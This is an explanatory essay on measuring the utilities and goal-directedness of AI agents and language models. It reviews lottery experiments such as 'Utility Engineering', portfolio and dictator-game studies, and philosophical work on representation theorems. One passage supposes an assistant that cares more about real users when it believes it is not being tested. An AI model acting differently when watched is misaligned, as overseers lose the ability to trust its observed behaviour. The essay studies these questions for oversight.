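People can nevertheless infer each other's goals. We assume that a grandmaster who wins a match for a large prize was trying to win, while a parent who beats a small child at chess may have been trying to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about goals and rationality that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and an observer of an AI agent needs some too. In the argument about the assistant, the premise that its behaviour shows its preferences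 includes such an assumption. The observer may be able to support it with evidence other than recorded behaviour, such as how developers trained the assistant.

### Does all behaviour maximise some utility?

One of Armstrong and Mindermann's constructions gives a reward of 1 to whatever action the agent takes in each state and 0 to every other action. An agent that takes the action with the greatest immediate reward will then follow the observed policy, whatever that policy is. A commenter in *What are we assuming about utility functions?* makes the similar point that every program behaves as if it were maximising some utility function.

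If outcomes are whole histories of what happens and what the agent does, any agent's behaviour maximises expected utility under some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to every history in which the agent always acts as it would in fact act, and 0 to all others. This works even for the assistant caught in the money pump, because a utility function can assign high utility to making the three swaps.

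If every agent maximises some utility function in this sense, learning that the assistant does so tells us nothing about it. The function is also far from unique. We could give the assistant's actual histories a utility of 1 and all others any lower numbers, and its behaviour would still maximise utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's uniqueness result doesn't help, because it requires preferences between all lotteries over histories, and we observe only which available course of action the assistant takes.

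The commenter considers several restrictions on the utility function and finds a problem with each. Requiring the function to be simple might exclude human values, which are complicated. Requiring it to depend only on the present state of the world would exclude people who care about the past. If it has to be comprehensible to humans, it can't represent an AI system that has developed the values of an octopus.

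These objections apply to using a single restriction for every possible agent. An observer studying one assistant can choose a narrower restriction. For example, the observer could describe outcomes only by the report and the computing time left, and assume that more time is always better. No utility function would then fit the three swaps, because they leave the assistant with the same report and less time.

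Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, study restrictions between these extremes. They start by applying the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to lotteries over histories, treating each history as a separate outcome. Suppose the assistant searches either an archive or the web, reaches the same state either way, and then writes a long or a short report. The axioms allow it to prefer a long report after the archive and a short one after the web.

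Their memorylessness axiom rules this out. It requires the assistant's preferences about what happens next to depend only on the present state. The utility of a history must then have the form

u(first step, then the rest) = r + m × u(the rest),

where r is a reward for the first step and m is a positive number that can also depend on that step. The usual sum of rewards requires a further axiom, which sets m to 1.

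Choices between lotteries can test these restrictions. Suppose a long report adds 4 and a short one adds 2. With r = 2 and m = 2 for the archive, and r = 1 and m = 1 for the web, the utilities are:

| | Long report | Short report |
|---|---|---|
| After the archive | 2 + 2 × 4 = 10 | 2 + 2 × 2 = 6 |
| After the web | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 2 = 3 |

An even chance of "archive, long" or "web, short" is worth (10 + 3)/2 = 6.5. An even chance of "archive, short" or "web, long" is worth (6 + 5)/2 = 5.5. Both lotteries give the same chance of each search method and each kind of report, so they would be equally good if rewards simply added up. An assistant that prefers the first therefore doesn't maximise a simple sum of rewards, though it may still be memoryless.

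A restriction can also be too narrow. An assistant might reasonably write shorter reports after a web search because it trusts web sources less. This would violate memorylessness unless the state includes how reliable the sources are. Adding reliability is sensible, but an observer who adds a new feature after every surprising choice will end up describing whole histories again. To avoid this, the observer can fix the description of outcomes first, then test whether the resulting utilities predict choices in situations not used to fit them.

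Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, restrict the reward function rather than the outcomes. They ask how much more likely one is to get a given policy by choosing a random reward function and finding a nearly optimal policy for it than by choosing a policy at random. In one version, the rewards are sparse, meaning close to zero in most places. An environment with ten states and four actions has 4¹⁰, or more than a million, policies that always take the same action in a given state. Each is optimal for some reward function. But there are only ten ways to reward arrival at a single state, so apart from ties, few policies are optimal for a reward that sparse.

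Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to estimate this ratio in small random environments. The most useful clue was how the policy moved the agent, since policies rated as more goal-directed kept it in place less often. They also tried to extend the idea to a language model, Llama 2 7B, by distinguishing versions they had trained on one word fragment per text from versions they had trained on every fragment. It is less clear that this difference is related to goals. Even a reliable measure of this kind would show only that some sparse reward explains the agent's behaviour well, not which reward the agent pursues or how much more it wants one outcome than another.

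## Lottery experiments on language models

Language models are convenient subjects for these measurements because an experimenter can ask a model the same question many times, each time in a new conversation, and count how often it gives each answer. These frequencies yield one set of utilities. The experimenter can then offer the model lotteries to see whether its choices fit those utilities.

### Utilities for 500 outcomes

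*Utility Engineering* does both. The researchers, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, tested 18 models with publicly available weights and five proprietary ones (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, some about the model (receiving a kayak, spending three hours on an infographic) and others about the world (a 10% fall in global poverty, an asteroid impact).

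In each question, the researchers presented the model with two outcomes, labelled A and B, as observations about the state of the world. They asked which implied state the model would prefer and told it to reply with one letter. They collected 20 answers for each pair, ten in each order.

The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and the researchers asked about only 8,965 of them. They began with random pairs and fitted utilities to the answers. They then kept adding pairs that included rarely tested outcomes and whose two outcomes had similar fitted utilities. The final utilities come from Thurstone's model, which gives each outcome its own average and error size. The researchers tested these utilities on random pairs left out of the fitting.

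| | GPT-4o | A model that answers at random |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the 20 answers that went to the more popular outcome | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Held-out choices that the utilities predicted | 92.0% | 50.3% |
| Cycles among sampled groups of three outcomes | about 2.5% | about 33% |

The random model scores above 50% in the first row because 20 coin tosses seldom split evenly. The researchers added this comparison to the version of *Utility Engineering* published at the NeurIPS conference; it was not in the February 2025 version. Across the models, the accuracy of the fitted utilities correlates at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

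These results support the transitivity part of the premise that the model's preferences satisfy the axioms. Goldstein's argument for cycles left open whether a language model gives each option the same weight regardless of the alternative, and for GPT-4o, one number per outcome does predict most choices.

A score of 92% is compatible with many unpredictable choices between similar outcomes. Imagine a model that ranks 500 outcomes, picks at random between any two within 42 places of each other, and otherwise always picks the higher one. About 16% of random pairs are that close. Someone who knew the full ranking would mispredict half of those and score about 92%. The average accuracy in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* has a similar limitation. To find a matching chance, an observer needs reliable choices between options that are close in value, and a high average over random pairs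 is weak evidence that those choices are reliable.

The accuracy score also tests only the ranking. A prediction counts as correct if the model usually picks the outcome with the higher utility, so cubing every utility would not change the score. *Utility Engineering* itself introduces utility functions as unique up to any transformation that preserves order. The distances between its fitted utilities come from the error rates and the assumption that errors are normally distributed.

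The researchers treat the first row of the table, which shows larger models choosing more decisively, as a sign of completeness. But an indifferent agent may split its answers evenly, and one with a preferential gap may give the same answer 20 times, so we can't tell from decisiveness whether the completeness axiom holds.

### The order of the options

Models sometimes choose a letter regardless of what it stands for. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered A whichever option was labeled A. It consistently chose the money when the researchers raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. In pairs where the model didn't clearly prefer either outcome, GPT-4o tended to answer A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B.

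The researchers interpret this as the models expressing indifference when they have to pick a letter. Averaging the results from the two orders turns "always A" into an even split between the options. Across a wide range of models, this averaging also made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices.

There are at least two other explanations. One is that GPT-4o may have no preference between the car and any sum within some range. We could check this by again testing a small improvement, such as raising the sum to $3,100.

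Or the letter A could simply have an advantage that adds to the value of whatever it labels. Averaging would improve predictions in this case too, because the advantage favours each outcome once. But it would distort the distances. Suppose the model's choices follow the logit formula, and the label A is worth as much as a utility difference of 3. If outcome X is better than Y by the amount in the first column, we get:

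| True difference | X chosen when labelled A | X chosen when labelled B | Average | Difference inferred from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 12% | 55% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 99% | 27% | 63% | 0.54 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 73% | 87% | 1.86 |

The ranking stays the same, but a true difference four times as large as another looks nine times as large. An experimenter can avoid this by averaging the log odds instead of the frequencies. With a true difference of 1, the log odds are 1 + 3 = 4 in one order and 1 − 3 = −2 in the other, and their average is 1.

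The wording of the question seems to matter less. The researchers translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the request, and changed the labels A and B. They also placed the questions after long extracts from a programming task. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, utilities from the different versions were strongly correlated, so the fitted numbers are unlikely to be an accident of one prompt. But a few utilities can change a lot even when the correlation over hundreds of outcomes is high, which matters if an overseer worries about those few outcomes.

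### Do lotteries have their expected utility?

To test for expected utility, the researchers added lotteries to the list, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They treated each lottery as one more outcome, fitted its utility from the model's choices, and compared that utility with the expected utility calculated from the lottery's possible results.

Suppose $100 has a fitted utility of 0.5 and $0 has a fitted utility of −0.7. A lottery with an even chance of each then has an expected utility of −0.1. If the utility fitted to the lottery from the model's choices is 0.1, the error is 0.2.

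We need this comparison to find out whether error rates and lotteries measure the same thing. It can also reveal weights that differ from the stated chances, because the utilities of $100 and $0 come from choices that involve no chances. The von Neumann–Morgenstern method doesn't allow this check, since it infers the utilities from the lotteries themselves.

The average size of the error falls as models become more capable, and its correlation with MMLU score is −0.87. The researchers conclude that larger models come closer to maximising expected utility.

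That trend doesn't show how close the best models come. The researchers plot the errors on an axis from 0.3 to 1.0, while the fitted utilities lie roughly between −3 and 3. An error of 0.3 would be only a twentieth of that range. But if a lottery's two prizes differed by 0.6 in utility, the same error could move the utility of an even gamble from halfway between them to equal to that of one prize. The size of an error also depends on the unit of utility, because doubling every mean and standard deviation in Thurstone's model leaves the predicted choices the same.

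The errors could have several causes. In the example, the lottery's utility is two thirds of the way from that of $0 to that of $100. The model might give a stated 50% a weight of two thirds, its choices might favor gambles, or its error rates might put the two prizes at the wrong distance from other outcomes. An average of absolute errors doesn't distinguish these causes. Reporting whether the lotteries' utilities are too high or too low at each stated chance would be more informative. For example, a model that overweights small chances of the better prize would assign too high a utility to lotteries with a 10% chance of it.

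Lotteries with even chances are also a weak test of whether the model uses the stated chances, because a model that ignored them and took a plain average of the two prizes would have no error. To support the premise that the model weights prizes by their stated chances, the experiment would have to include lotteries with unequal chances and find a low error on those in particular.

This version of the test assumes that the model's credences equal the stated chances once it supposes that the lottery is real, and that it supposes the same background each time. The researchers acknowledge a difficulty, because the prompts don't specify what else is true. If a model already believes that a cure for cancer exists, the observation that cancer has been cured tells it nothing new and may get a low utility. This makes comparing models risky, since a difference in fitted utility may reflect a difference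 in belief. The researchers say they found little distortion of this kind in practice.

### Lotteries with unstated chances

In another version of the test, the model must supply the probabilities itself. The researchers compared the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" with an average of the utilities of individual candidates winning. More capable models again make smaller errors, though the correlation is weaker, at −0.68. The researchers take this as evidence that models consider the underlying events and don't merely apply a formula to numbers in the prompt.

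As in Jeffrey's theory, the value of a Democratic victory should be the average value of the ways it could come true, weighted by the model's credences, so we need to know those credences. Suppose there are only two possible candidates, with utilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and a Democratic victory has a utility of 0.6. This fits expected utility if the model thinks that each candidate is equally likely to be the winner, given that a Democrat wins. If the experimenter thinks the first candidate's chance is 80%, the calculated average is

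0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78,

and the model appears to be wrong by 0.18. It may simply disagree about the election.

This version therefore doesn't need the premise that the model accepts stated chances, but it needs another source of probabilities. If the experimenter supplies them, they are extraneous probabilities again. If the model reports them, the experimenter must assume that it uses the same probabilities when it chooses.

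The test is also less demanding when the possible results have similar utilities. If their utilities all lie between 0.55 and 0.65, every set of credences gives an average in that range, so a low error can be easy to achieve.

In a related experiment on steps towards a goal, the researchers wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting points and two endings. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't. If he works hard, he has a 70% chance of getting it and a 30% chance of burning out and leaving. If he doesn't, the chances are 20% and 80%. If the promotion is worth 1 and burning out is worth −1, working hard should be worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and not working hard 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The researchers measured how closely a model's four utilities could fit this kind of pattern when the values of the endings were chosen to give the best fit.

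More capable models fit better, with a correlation of −0.56 between the error and the MMLU score. When the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely, the errors were much larger and no longer fell with capability. So the models' utilities for "Bob works hard" seem to reflect beliefs about what hard work leads to. This counts in favour of expected utility, but it also shows that a number fitted to an intermediate step can mix utilities with beliefs.

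### Utilities in the activations

The researchers also looked for utilities inside the models. As a network processes text, it computes many numbers called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, with weights chosen so that the sum predicts something of interest. The researchers gave a model one outcome at a time and trained probes to predict the outcome's average utility and error size, using the model's own choices as training data.

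The probes predicted choices barely better than chance for Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest of the three models in the main comparison. They did better for Llama 3.1 8B and better still for Llama 3.3 70B, where their accuracy approached that of the utilities fitted directly to choices. Activations from later layers generally gave smaller errors.

The probe is applied to each outcome without the alternative present, so in the larger models the information that predicts the choice is there before the model compares outcomes. This makes it more plausible that the model has a stable evaluation of each outcome rather than forming a new one for each pair.

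The probes can't show whether the distances between utilities are right, because the researchers trained them on the same choices and with the same model of errors. If averaging over answer orders had distorted the scale, a good probe would reproduce the distortion. The probes also leave open whether the network uses this information when it chooses, and whether using it would amount to a desire.

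### Axioms in a portfolio experiment

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports tests of 12 newer models that were publicly available in June 2026, none of which reasoned before answering. Each question offered two investment portfolios, each described by its expected annual return and its standard deviation, which measures how widely the returns vary. The model had to choose one by answering with a single letter.

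For the seven models with public weights, the experimenters read the scores of the letters directly. For the other five, they mostly estimated the probabilities from repeated answers. Apart from the last column, each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect:

| Model | Completeness | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Risk aversion (β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
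| Qwen 3 14B | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.003 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 0.004 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.005 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.004 |
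| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 0.004 |

Some of these names suggest the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but the measures are different. Completeness here is the probability that the model answers with one of the permitted letters. Llama 3.1 70B scores lower because it gives about a quarter of its probability to other tokens, which is a failure to follow instructions. A model with large gaps in its preferences could still score 1 by always answering A.

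Reflexivity measures how evenly a model chooses between two letters when both stand for the same portfolio. A model that gives each letter a probability of one half scores 1. Qwen 3 8B's score of 0.014 corresponds to choosing the same letter more than 99% of the time, a gap of about 5 in log odds. In that model, an extra percentage point of expected return changes the log odds by about 0.31. If the favoured letter had the same advantage in every question, that advantage would outweigh about 16 percentage points of expected return.

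The experimenters report that the bias appears only when the portfolios are the same or nearly so. They regard it as harmless when the portfolios are identical, since the investor gets the same thing either way. But it could interfere with measuring utilities, because a letter could decide the choices used to find a matching chance. In their other tests, they presented each pair in both orders and averaged the log odds, which removes any constant advantage.

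The transitivity scores agree with those from *Utility Engineering*. Cycles are rare, although Claude 4.5 Haiku failed about one test in seven. Every model also preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk to one that was worse on both counts.

All 12 models scored 1 on a measure of continuity that the table omits. The experimenters took one portfolio that the model ranked below a reference portfolio and another that it ranked above, then moved from one to the other in small steps. The model passed if its preference switched. It would pass even if the switch were abrupt, so a score of 1 doesn't show that the model is ever indifferent, and an agent with lexical utilities could get the same score.

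Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, the odds of choosing one portfolio over another should stay the same when we add a third that is clearly worse than both. For Gemma 4 31B, a score of 0.122 corresponds to a change in these odds by a factor of about 15. For example, adding the third portfolio might raise the odds from 3:1 to 45:1. The ranking would stay the same, but the utility difference in the logit model would rise from log 3 ≈ 1.10 to log 45 ≈ 3.81. These results count against utilities based on error rates, since the utility differences depend on which other options are available.

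None of the six measures tests the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom, which is a different condition, about mixtures of lotteries. The expected utility test in *Utility Engineering* provides indirect evidence about the axiom, since a model that passed the test exactly would satisfy it.

### Where does the caution come from?

The last column of the table comes from fitting a particular utility function. If a return of x% has utility x − βx², the expected utility of a portfolio with mean return μ and standard deviation σ is

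μ − β(σ² + μ²),

because the average of x² is σ² + μ². A positive β means that the investor dislikes variation, and all 12 models have a positive β.

The models differ enough in β to make different choices. Suppose one portfolio has a return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a riskier one has a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%. Squaring each portfolio's return and standard deviation and adding them gives 136 and 1,000, so the riskier portfolio is better if β is below (10 − 6)/(1,000 − 136) ≈ 0.0046. The two Qwen models should choose the riskier portfolio, while GPT-4o and Ministral 3 should choose the safer one.

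The prompts give each portfolio's mean and standard deviation but no probabilities. Many different lotteries share the same mean and standard deviation, so the model has to imagine the rest of the distribution or ignore it. This makes no difference under the formula above, but it would under most other utility functions. The formula also can't be right for every return, because with Ministral's β of about 0.0114, utility falls as returns rise above 44%. The portfolios have standard deviations of up to 55%.

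A more serious problem for the argument about utilities is that caution need not come from the utility function. Suppose an agent values each extra percentage point equally but gives bad results more weight than their probabilities, as rank-dependent theory allows. If returns follow a normal distribution, this agent values a portfolio at μ − kσ for some positive constant k, so it demands a higher return for more risk. The experiment's analysis sets the weights equal to the probabilities, so all the caution is attributed to utility.

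The two explanations predict different effects of risk. Under the rank-dependent formula, increasing the standard deviation from 10% to 20% lowers the score by as much as increasing it from 20% to 30%. Under the quadratic formula, with the mean unchanged, the reductions are 300β and 500β. The quadratic formula fits well, explaining between 89% and 98% of the variation in the scores of the models with public weights. But we would need to know how well the rank-dependent formula fits the same data before treating β as a fact about a model's utilities.

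The experimenters also tested their method on models whose preferences they had set. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B to choose as if β were 0.0001 and another as if β were 0.0045, then estimated β from portfolios they had left out of the training. The estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. The experimenters state that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but each target is more than three of the printed standard errors away from its estimate. The estimates are still close for practical purposes, so the method recovers a utility function of the assumed form when the model has been given one.

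Training also raised the reflexivity score from 0.836 to about 0.99, so biases towards a letter aren't inevitable. However, the copy with the higher β became more sensitive to irrelevant options, scoring 0.800 instead of 0.920. The training and the test used the same kind of question, and a model could learn to answer it without becoming more or less cautious in anything else it does.

### Sharing money and searching for work

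*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, studied choices in two other settings. One was based on the dictator game, in which the model decides how to divide a sum with someone who has no say. Most of the models favoured equal splits.

Cook and colleagues estimated the models' dislike of inequality with a formula by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. A player who gets more than the other has a utility equal to their own payment minus b times the difference. Someone who keeps x dollars out of 10, where x is at least 5, therefore has a utility of

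x − b(2x − 10) = (1 − 2b)x + 10b.

The player keeps everything if b is below one half, because utility then rises with x, and shares equally if b is above one half. An equal split therefore implies that b is at least one half, but values of 0.6 and 6 would lead to the same choice. To narrow b down, an experimenter has to vary how much the player gives up by sharing. Cook and colleagues found that the estimated dislike of inequality is stronger than experiments typically find in people.

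These preferences were easy to shift. Models chose more selfishly when the prompt hid the social context. Control vectors, which are directions that experimenters add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, had a similar effect. Telling the model to adopt a persona had less effect.

The models may still have had real preferences before these changes. An agent that cares about fairness has good reason to treat "you get $8 and another person gets $2" differently from a problem that doesn't mention another person. These are different outcomes for this agent, so its choices can change with the framing without violating any of the axioms. A control vector alters the network's computation, so a change in choices after such an intervention is compatible with stable preferences before it. But given these results, an observer can't assume that utilities measured in one setting carry over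 to a prompt that describes the choice differently.

Personas have much larger effects in some other settings. *Utility Engineering* reports utilities fitted to the answers Llama 3.3 70B gave when told that it was a particular American politician. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. Changing one sentence can therefore produce quite different utilities from the same network. For the argument about the assistant, the observer would have to say whether the utilities belong to the network or to the character it is playing.

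The other setting in *What Do LLMs Want?* was a job search, based on a model by the economist John McCall. The player receives wage offers one at a time and can accept each offer or wait for a better one. More patient players hold out for higher wages, so a player's decisions reveal how much it discounts the future.

Suppose each offer is either $10 or $20 per period, with equal chances, and the player earns nothing while searching. An accepted job lasts forever. The player should reject $10 only if their discount factor, γ, is greater than 2/3. More generally, if the player thinks the next offer will be $20 with probability q, the threshold is 1/(1 + q). A player who thinks q is only 0.2 should wait only if γ is above 0.83. The patience an experimenter infers from the player's choices therefore depends on the player's expectations, which the experimenter normally takes from the description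 of the game.

Cook and colleagues found that the models' decisions in this game were harder to explain by any consistent preferences than their decisions about sharing money, and that the preferences they did find were more fragile. The models' preferences may violate the axioms, or the models may have planned poorly in a game where the right decision about one offer depends on all the offers that might follow.

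*Utility Engineering* measured patience more simply by asking models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums later. The researchers dropped models whose answers did not form a consistent curve. GPT-4o's answers fit hyperbolic discounting, where the discount factor varies with the delay, much better than discounting by a constant factor, which inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes.

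### From answers to actions

Almost all this evidence consists of answers to hypothetical questions. Such answers aren't enough to support the premise that an agent's behaviour shows its preferences, because an overseer wants to predict what the agent will do when its choice has consequences.

*Utility Engineering* asks open-ended questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire, and checks whether the answer is the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models named that option more than 60% of the time, and the rate rose with capability. This is far better than chance, since there are many paintings to choose from. So the utilities predict something beyond the choice of a letter, though the model is still describing what it would do.

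The connection is weaker in smaller models. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer like a simulated assembly of American citizens. On new pairs of outcomes, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. But it gave its highest-utility option in only 30.0% of open-ended questions, down from 36.6% before training. An overseer who looked only at the paired choices could predict the model's choice in another pair well, but would predict its freely written answers poorly.

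A direct test would observe the choices an agent makes while carrying out a task. For instance, the report-writing assistant could choose between search methods that actually succeed or fail at known rates, and the observer could compare its choices with the utilities from its earlier answers. Among these experiments, the job search comes closest to such a test, because each decision affects what the model faces next. Preferences were least consistent in that experiment.

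The named models all date from June 2026 or earlier. Both *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* and *Utility Engineering* ask for an immediate answer. The portfolio study describes its measure as the preference a model has before it reasons, and leaves open whether that preference persists when the model deliberates. An agent that plans in many steps may weigh the same lottery differently by the time it acts.

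## Whether the representing function is the agent's own utility function

Suppose the assistant's preferences satisfy every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom, it weighs outcomes by their stated chances, and the observer has recorded its preferences correctly. Then the function u, which assigns 1 to a full report (A), 0.8 to a partial report (B) and 0 to no report (C), represents those preferences. The argument's last premise is that u is also the assistant's own utility function. If so, the step from no report to a partial one matters to the assistant four times as much as the step from a partial report to a full one. The uniqueness result doesn't establish this premise, because it compares u only with other functions whose expected values rank the lotteries as the assistant does.

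### Rival formulas

We can describe the same preferences with different numbers if we also change the formula. Let v = exp(u), which means raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power u. Instead of taking the expected value, take a geometric mean weighted by the chances. To do this, raise the value of each outcome to the power of its chance and multiply the results. The gamble with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C is then worth

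2.718^0.8 × 1^0.2 = 2.226,

which is also the value of B. The geometric mean of v always equals exp(expected utility), and exp increases with its input, so the two formulas rank all lotteries in the same order. But B is now only (2.226 − 1)/(2.718 − 1) ≈ 71% of the way from C to A.

A third formula averages the squares of the values and takes the square root:

| How the formula combines values | A | B | C | Position of B between C and A |
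|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 80% |
| Geometric mean | 2.718 | 2.226 | 1 | 71% |
| Root mean square | 1 | 0.894 | 0 | 89% |

The second row could describe an assistant that wants a partial report less than u suggests but is cautious, so it still requires an 80% chance of A before it gambles. The third could describe one that wants a partial report more than u suggests but likes gambling. We could put B anywhere between C and A by replacing exp with other increasing functions. An even lottery over A and B exposed the rank-dependent assistant, but no lottery can distinguish these descriptions.

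Suppose an assistant ranks lotteries by the geometric mean of the number of sources in its report. It is indifferent between 10 sources for sure and an even chance of 5 or 20, because √(5 × 20) = 10. Two descriptions fit these choices. The assistant may value every source equally and be cautious, in which case going from 10 sources to 20 matters twice as much to it as going from 5 to 10. Or it may maximise expected utility and value every doubling equally, in which case the two steps matter equally.

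### Sen, Weymark and Zynda

Economists have debated whether the representing function measures a person's welfare. In 1955 John Harsanyi proved that if individuals and society all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and society's preferences respect unanimous individual ones, then a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities represents society's preferences. He took this to support utilitarianism. Amartya Sen objected that these utilities need not measure how well off people are, and John Weymark later developed the objection. Any increasing transformation of a person's utilities also represents that person's preferences if we adjust the expected-utility formula to match, so the theorem can't show which version measures welfare.

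The choice between u and v can change what a utilitarian should do. Suppose two users have the same preferences, and each is indifferent between a short report and a 55% chance of a full one. We can give both a short report, or give one a full report and the other nothing. Using u, the totals are 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.1 and 1 + 0 = 1, so both should get a short report. Using v, they are 1.73 + 1.73 ≈ 3.47 and 2.72 + 1 = 3.72, so one should get a full report and the other nothing. Under both descriptions, each user makes the same choices between lotteries.

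The philosopher Lyle Zynda, in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000), made a similar argument about credences. He replaced each probability p with a credence of 9p + 1. Chances of 80% and 20% become credences of 8.2 and 2.8, and certainty becomes 10. These credences violate the laws of probability, since 8.2 and 2.8 add up to 11. But we can recover the same preferences by multiplying each outcome's utility by its credence, subtracting the utility once, and adding the results:

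- The gamble: (8.2 × 1 − 1) + (2.8 × 0 − 0) = 7.2.
- B for sure: 10 × 0.8 − 0.8 = 7.2.

Every option's value is nine times its expected utility, so the ranking never changes.

Zynda considered treating as real only what all such representations share, and concluded that degrees of belief would then be purely ordinal. If we applied the same principle to utility, the three rows of the table would share only the order of A, B and C. This would leave only the ranking that Pareto allowed, even though the assistant's matching chance of 80% would still be a fact about its preferences.

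Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, object that an ordering leaves too much unexplained. You can decide immediately whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but you would need longer to choose between Bush and Dick Cheney being an alien. The size of the difference in confidence helps to explain this, while the order alone can't. Similarly, differences in strength of desire could explain why some choices between outcomes are slower or less reliable than others. But such evidence might support different distances between outcomes from those that lotteries give. For example, an assistant's error rates might put B halfway between C and A when its choices over lotteries put B elsewhere.

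### Being representable as an expected utility maximiser

Meacham and Weisberg also argue that we can't learn what credences and utilities are from representation theorems. We can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but that doesn't make it one. Likewise, an agent we can represent as maximising expected utility may not have the corresponding beliefs and desires.

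In their example, Sherlock Holmes suffers a blow to the head and acquires the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, including a strong desire to put Irene Adler in danger. But his preferences between actions stay the same, and he continues to protect her. Since the theorem uses only his preferences, it still assigns him his old utilities.

One could reply that this is impossible, because part of desiring something is preferring actions that bring it about. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this reply adds an assumption to the theorem, and they pose a dilemma for anyone who makes it. If the assumption is an empirical claim about people, the evidence is unfavourable. Many people would drive across town to save $10 on $50 of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. Theories such as rank-dependent utility also predict human choices better than expected utility theory does. The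 claim could be limited to people who satisfy the axioms, but Meacham and Weisberg think such people are too unlike us for psychology to support any precise claim about their minds.

If we instead define utility as whatever function the theorem produces, the claim is true by definition. But then we need a reason to think utility in this sense is related to desire. Advice to maximise expected utility would also be empty, because any agent with such utilities would already be following it.

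The first half of the dilemma is weaker for AI agents. Evidence about human shoppers does not show how a trained agent works, and researchers may be able to study an agent that nearly satisfies the axioms. They can also examine and alter its internal states, but they would still need this evidence in addition to the theorem. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* distinguishes measuring degrees of belief and desire from justifying decision theory's claims about them. An observer can use expected utility theory to measure the assistant's utilities, much as we use the expansion of mercury to measure temperature, but the measurement does not justify the theory.

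### Utility as a summary of preference

A behaviourist about utility can accept all this and deny that it matters. On this view, utilities are a convenient way to record preferences, so the three rows of the table record the same facts, and we use expected utility by convention. Given that convention, B's position is 80%, the observer has nothing further to get wrong, and the last premise is true by definition. The view avoids claims about hidden states, and the observer can still predict every choice between lotteries.

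However, utility defined this way can't explain the assistant's choices. Saying that it chose B because B had more utility would only mean that it chose B because it preferred B. The view also rules out some distinctions that an overseer cares about. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a draft paper, points out that anyone who takes preferences to be the only underlying facts must also treat state-dependent utilities as just another notation for the same preferences. There would then be no fact about whether the assistant is 80% confident that it is being tested and cares more about real users, or thinks a test and a real user are equally likely and cares about them equally.

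Economists and philosophers of economics disagree about this view. Keeling and Street (2024) report in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that it is widespread in microeconomics, while mentalists hold that credences and utilities are real mental states that explain behaviour. Franz Dietrich and Christian List defend mentalism, arguing that behaviourists confuse the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Preferences can be more than choices even if choices are our main evidence about them. Samir Okasha thinks mentalism suits descriptive uses of decision theory better, but that normative uses require the behaviourist reading.

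Johanna Thoma defends a behavioural account of preference against the objection that we can't identify an agent's preferences without knowing its beliefs, as in the earlier case of the apple and the wax banana. Thoma accepts that economists have to consider how agents see their options, but argues that preferences between options seen that way can still be behavioural. The assistant that doubts delivery would see its options as promises of reports, so its measured utilities would still become outdated when someone repaired the delivery system.

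### Utility as the best interpretation of behaviour

Interpretationists think an agent has whatever beliefs and desires make the best overall sense of its behaviour. Functionalists think a desire is a state with a certain role, such as leading an agent to act in ways it believes will satisfy the desire. In *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, Elliott (2017) uses "preference functionalism" for the view that an agent's preferences largely settle its credences, and notes that this view is compatible with credences being real.

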